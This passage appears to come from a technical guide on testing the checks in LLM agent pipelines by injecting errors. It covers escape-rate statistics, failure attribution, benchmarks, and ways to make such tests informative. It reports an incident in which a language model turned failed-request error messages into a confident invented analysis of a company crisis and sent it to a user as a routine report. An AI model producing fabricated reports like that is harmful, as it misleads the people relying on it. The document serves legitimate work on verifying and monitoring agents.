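When no injected error escapes in any run, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. After 60 runs, for example, the limit is nearly 5%, because a pipeline with that escape rate would still produce a perfect score one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an escape, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

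The limit is much higher if the tests aren't independent. If the 60 errors came from 12 documents with five errors each, and the errors in each document were always caught or missed together, the experiment would amount to 12 tests and the limit would be about 22%. Kwon found no wrong claims among 178 produced by a review procedure, but declined to use the corresponding limit as a bound on the real error rate, partly because the claims weren't independent.

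Even 3,000 successful tests set a limit only for errors of the kind injected. Wu reviewed 15 incidents in the personal-assistant system to see whether the automatic checks already in place could have caught them. They would have fully caught none and given a partial warning for two. Finding none fully caught was nearly guaranteed, because the study selected failures that had already got past the checks. The more informative finding is that 12 of the 15 incidents involved a kind of problem no one had thought to check for.

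One incident in the study shows how hard validation gaps are to anticipate. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and a script saved the error messages where the next step expected summaries of notes. A language model then turned the messages into a confident analysis of a crisis at the company Hugging Face, which the system sent to its user as a routine report. An experimenter who planted false figures in the notes could have run thousands of tests without discovering this gap.

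### Other explanations for a result

A wrong final answer doesn't show which check failed. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of their failed runs "incorrect verification", but the original errors were of five kinds: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 faulty task descriptions. Checking claims against their sources could catch the fabrications, but it wouldn't help a verifier that had received the wrong task.

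Reading the record afterwards often doesn't settle the question either. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.6% of cases on one benchmark and 5.2% on another. Some of these cases may not have a single right answer, since *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can each be a defensible cause of the same failure.

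Some existing labels also attribute failures of the surrounding software to agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 hand-built runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed the failure to one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

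When an error is injected, the experimenter knows where it entered but not which of several later checks should have caught it. To find out, the experimenter can repair one check at a time and rerun the pipeline from the same point. *AgenTracer* (2025) similarly combines replayed runs and injected faults to label the responsible step in more than 2,000 failures.

An agent that adopts an error may also have had no evidence against it at the time. *SSCBench* reports 44 runs in which an agent adopted an injected error and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. The other 27 show that the error spread, but they don't show that the agent ignored contrary evidence. The remedy in those cases is to make the agent look up the evidence sooner, which a stronger model wouldn't necessarily do.

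The injection method can create the same situation. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the software changes an argument, for example from London to Manchester, after the agent has written its request to a tool and before the tool runs. The agent can't refuse the altered request, only notice that the reply concerns Manchester.

Some errors make no difference to the task, so failing to stop them may not matter. Ghafouri rated only 12 of the 416 planted errors at the highest level of potential harm, using fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. In 9 of 40 sampled cases where a judge called a misreported value safe, the explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the patient's record. Whether these count as misses depends on how much the value matters. A pipeline's owner should therefore decide which errors would be harmful before seeing which ones got through. A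 high reach can also mislead if the task itself carries the error forward, as in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic chains.

Results also go out of date. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues give collection dates for their results and warn that a company can change a hosted model without changing how users access it. Scores can vary even when nobody deliberately changes anything. Two of Kwon's review procedures used identical prompts in their first round, yet one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20. Kwon hadn't confirmed that the model version and settings were the same.

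### Making the tests more informative

Testing with a mix of errors makes it less likely that one kind of gap will go unnoticed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models struggled most with omissions, which are steps missing from an argument. Ghafouri's judges struggled most with misreported values, and a majority of them caught only 35%. The hardest kind of error varies between checks, so the results should list each kind separately.

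*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting faults into cloud software, notes that a fault preventing a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets false information spread. If people supply any of the pipeline's input, the set of injected errors should also include human mistakes. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), tests based mainly on language models' programming errors miss human errors much more often.

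The experimenter must also make sure that the checks aren't reacting to signs of the injection itself, such as an odd change of wording. *CatchBench* (2026) proposes building a simple detector that looks only for such signs. If it can separate the injected runs from the clean ones, a real check might be relying on those signs too. *CatchBench* also requires that each fault match a documented failure and that people confirm a sample of the faults are genuine, although one version of the benchmark doesn't meet this last requirement.

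Replaying past incidents is a good way to include errors that an experimenter wouldn't have invented. Wu's team tested the personal-assistant system with 16 deliberate failures, 10 based on earlier incidents and 6 aimed at suspected weaknesses. The checks missed some at first but caught all 16 after the team added more checks, which shows that the known gaps were closed. For evidence about new errors, the owner should reserve some incidents for testing and not show them to the people who write the checks.

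The owner should repeat the tests after any change to a model, prompt, tool or source format. The owner can start by planting one obvious error before each gate, mainly to confirm that the gate is running, and then run the full set if the change might affect what the gates catch. If the scores differ from earlier ones, rerunning the old configuration alongside the new one helps show whether the change caused the difference. If the old configuration's scores have also moved, the cause may be chance or an unannounced update to the model.
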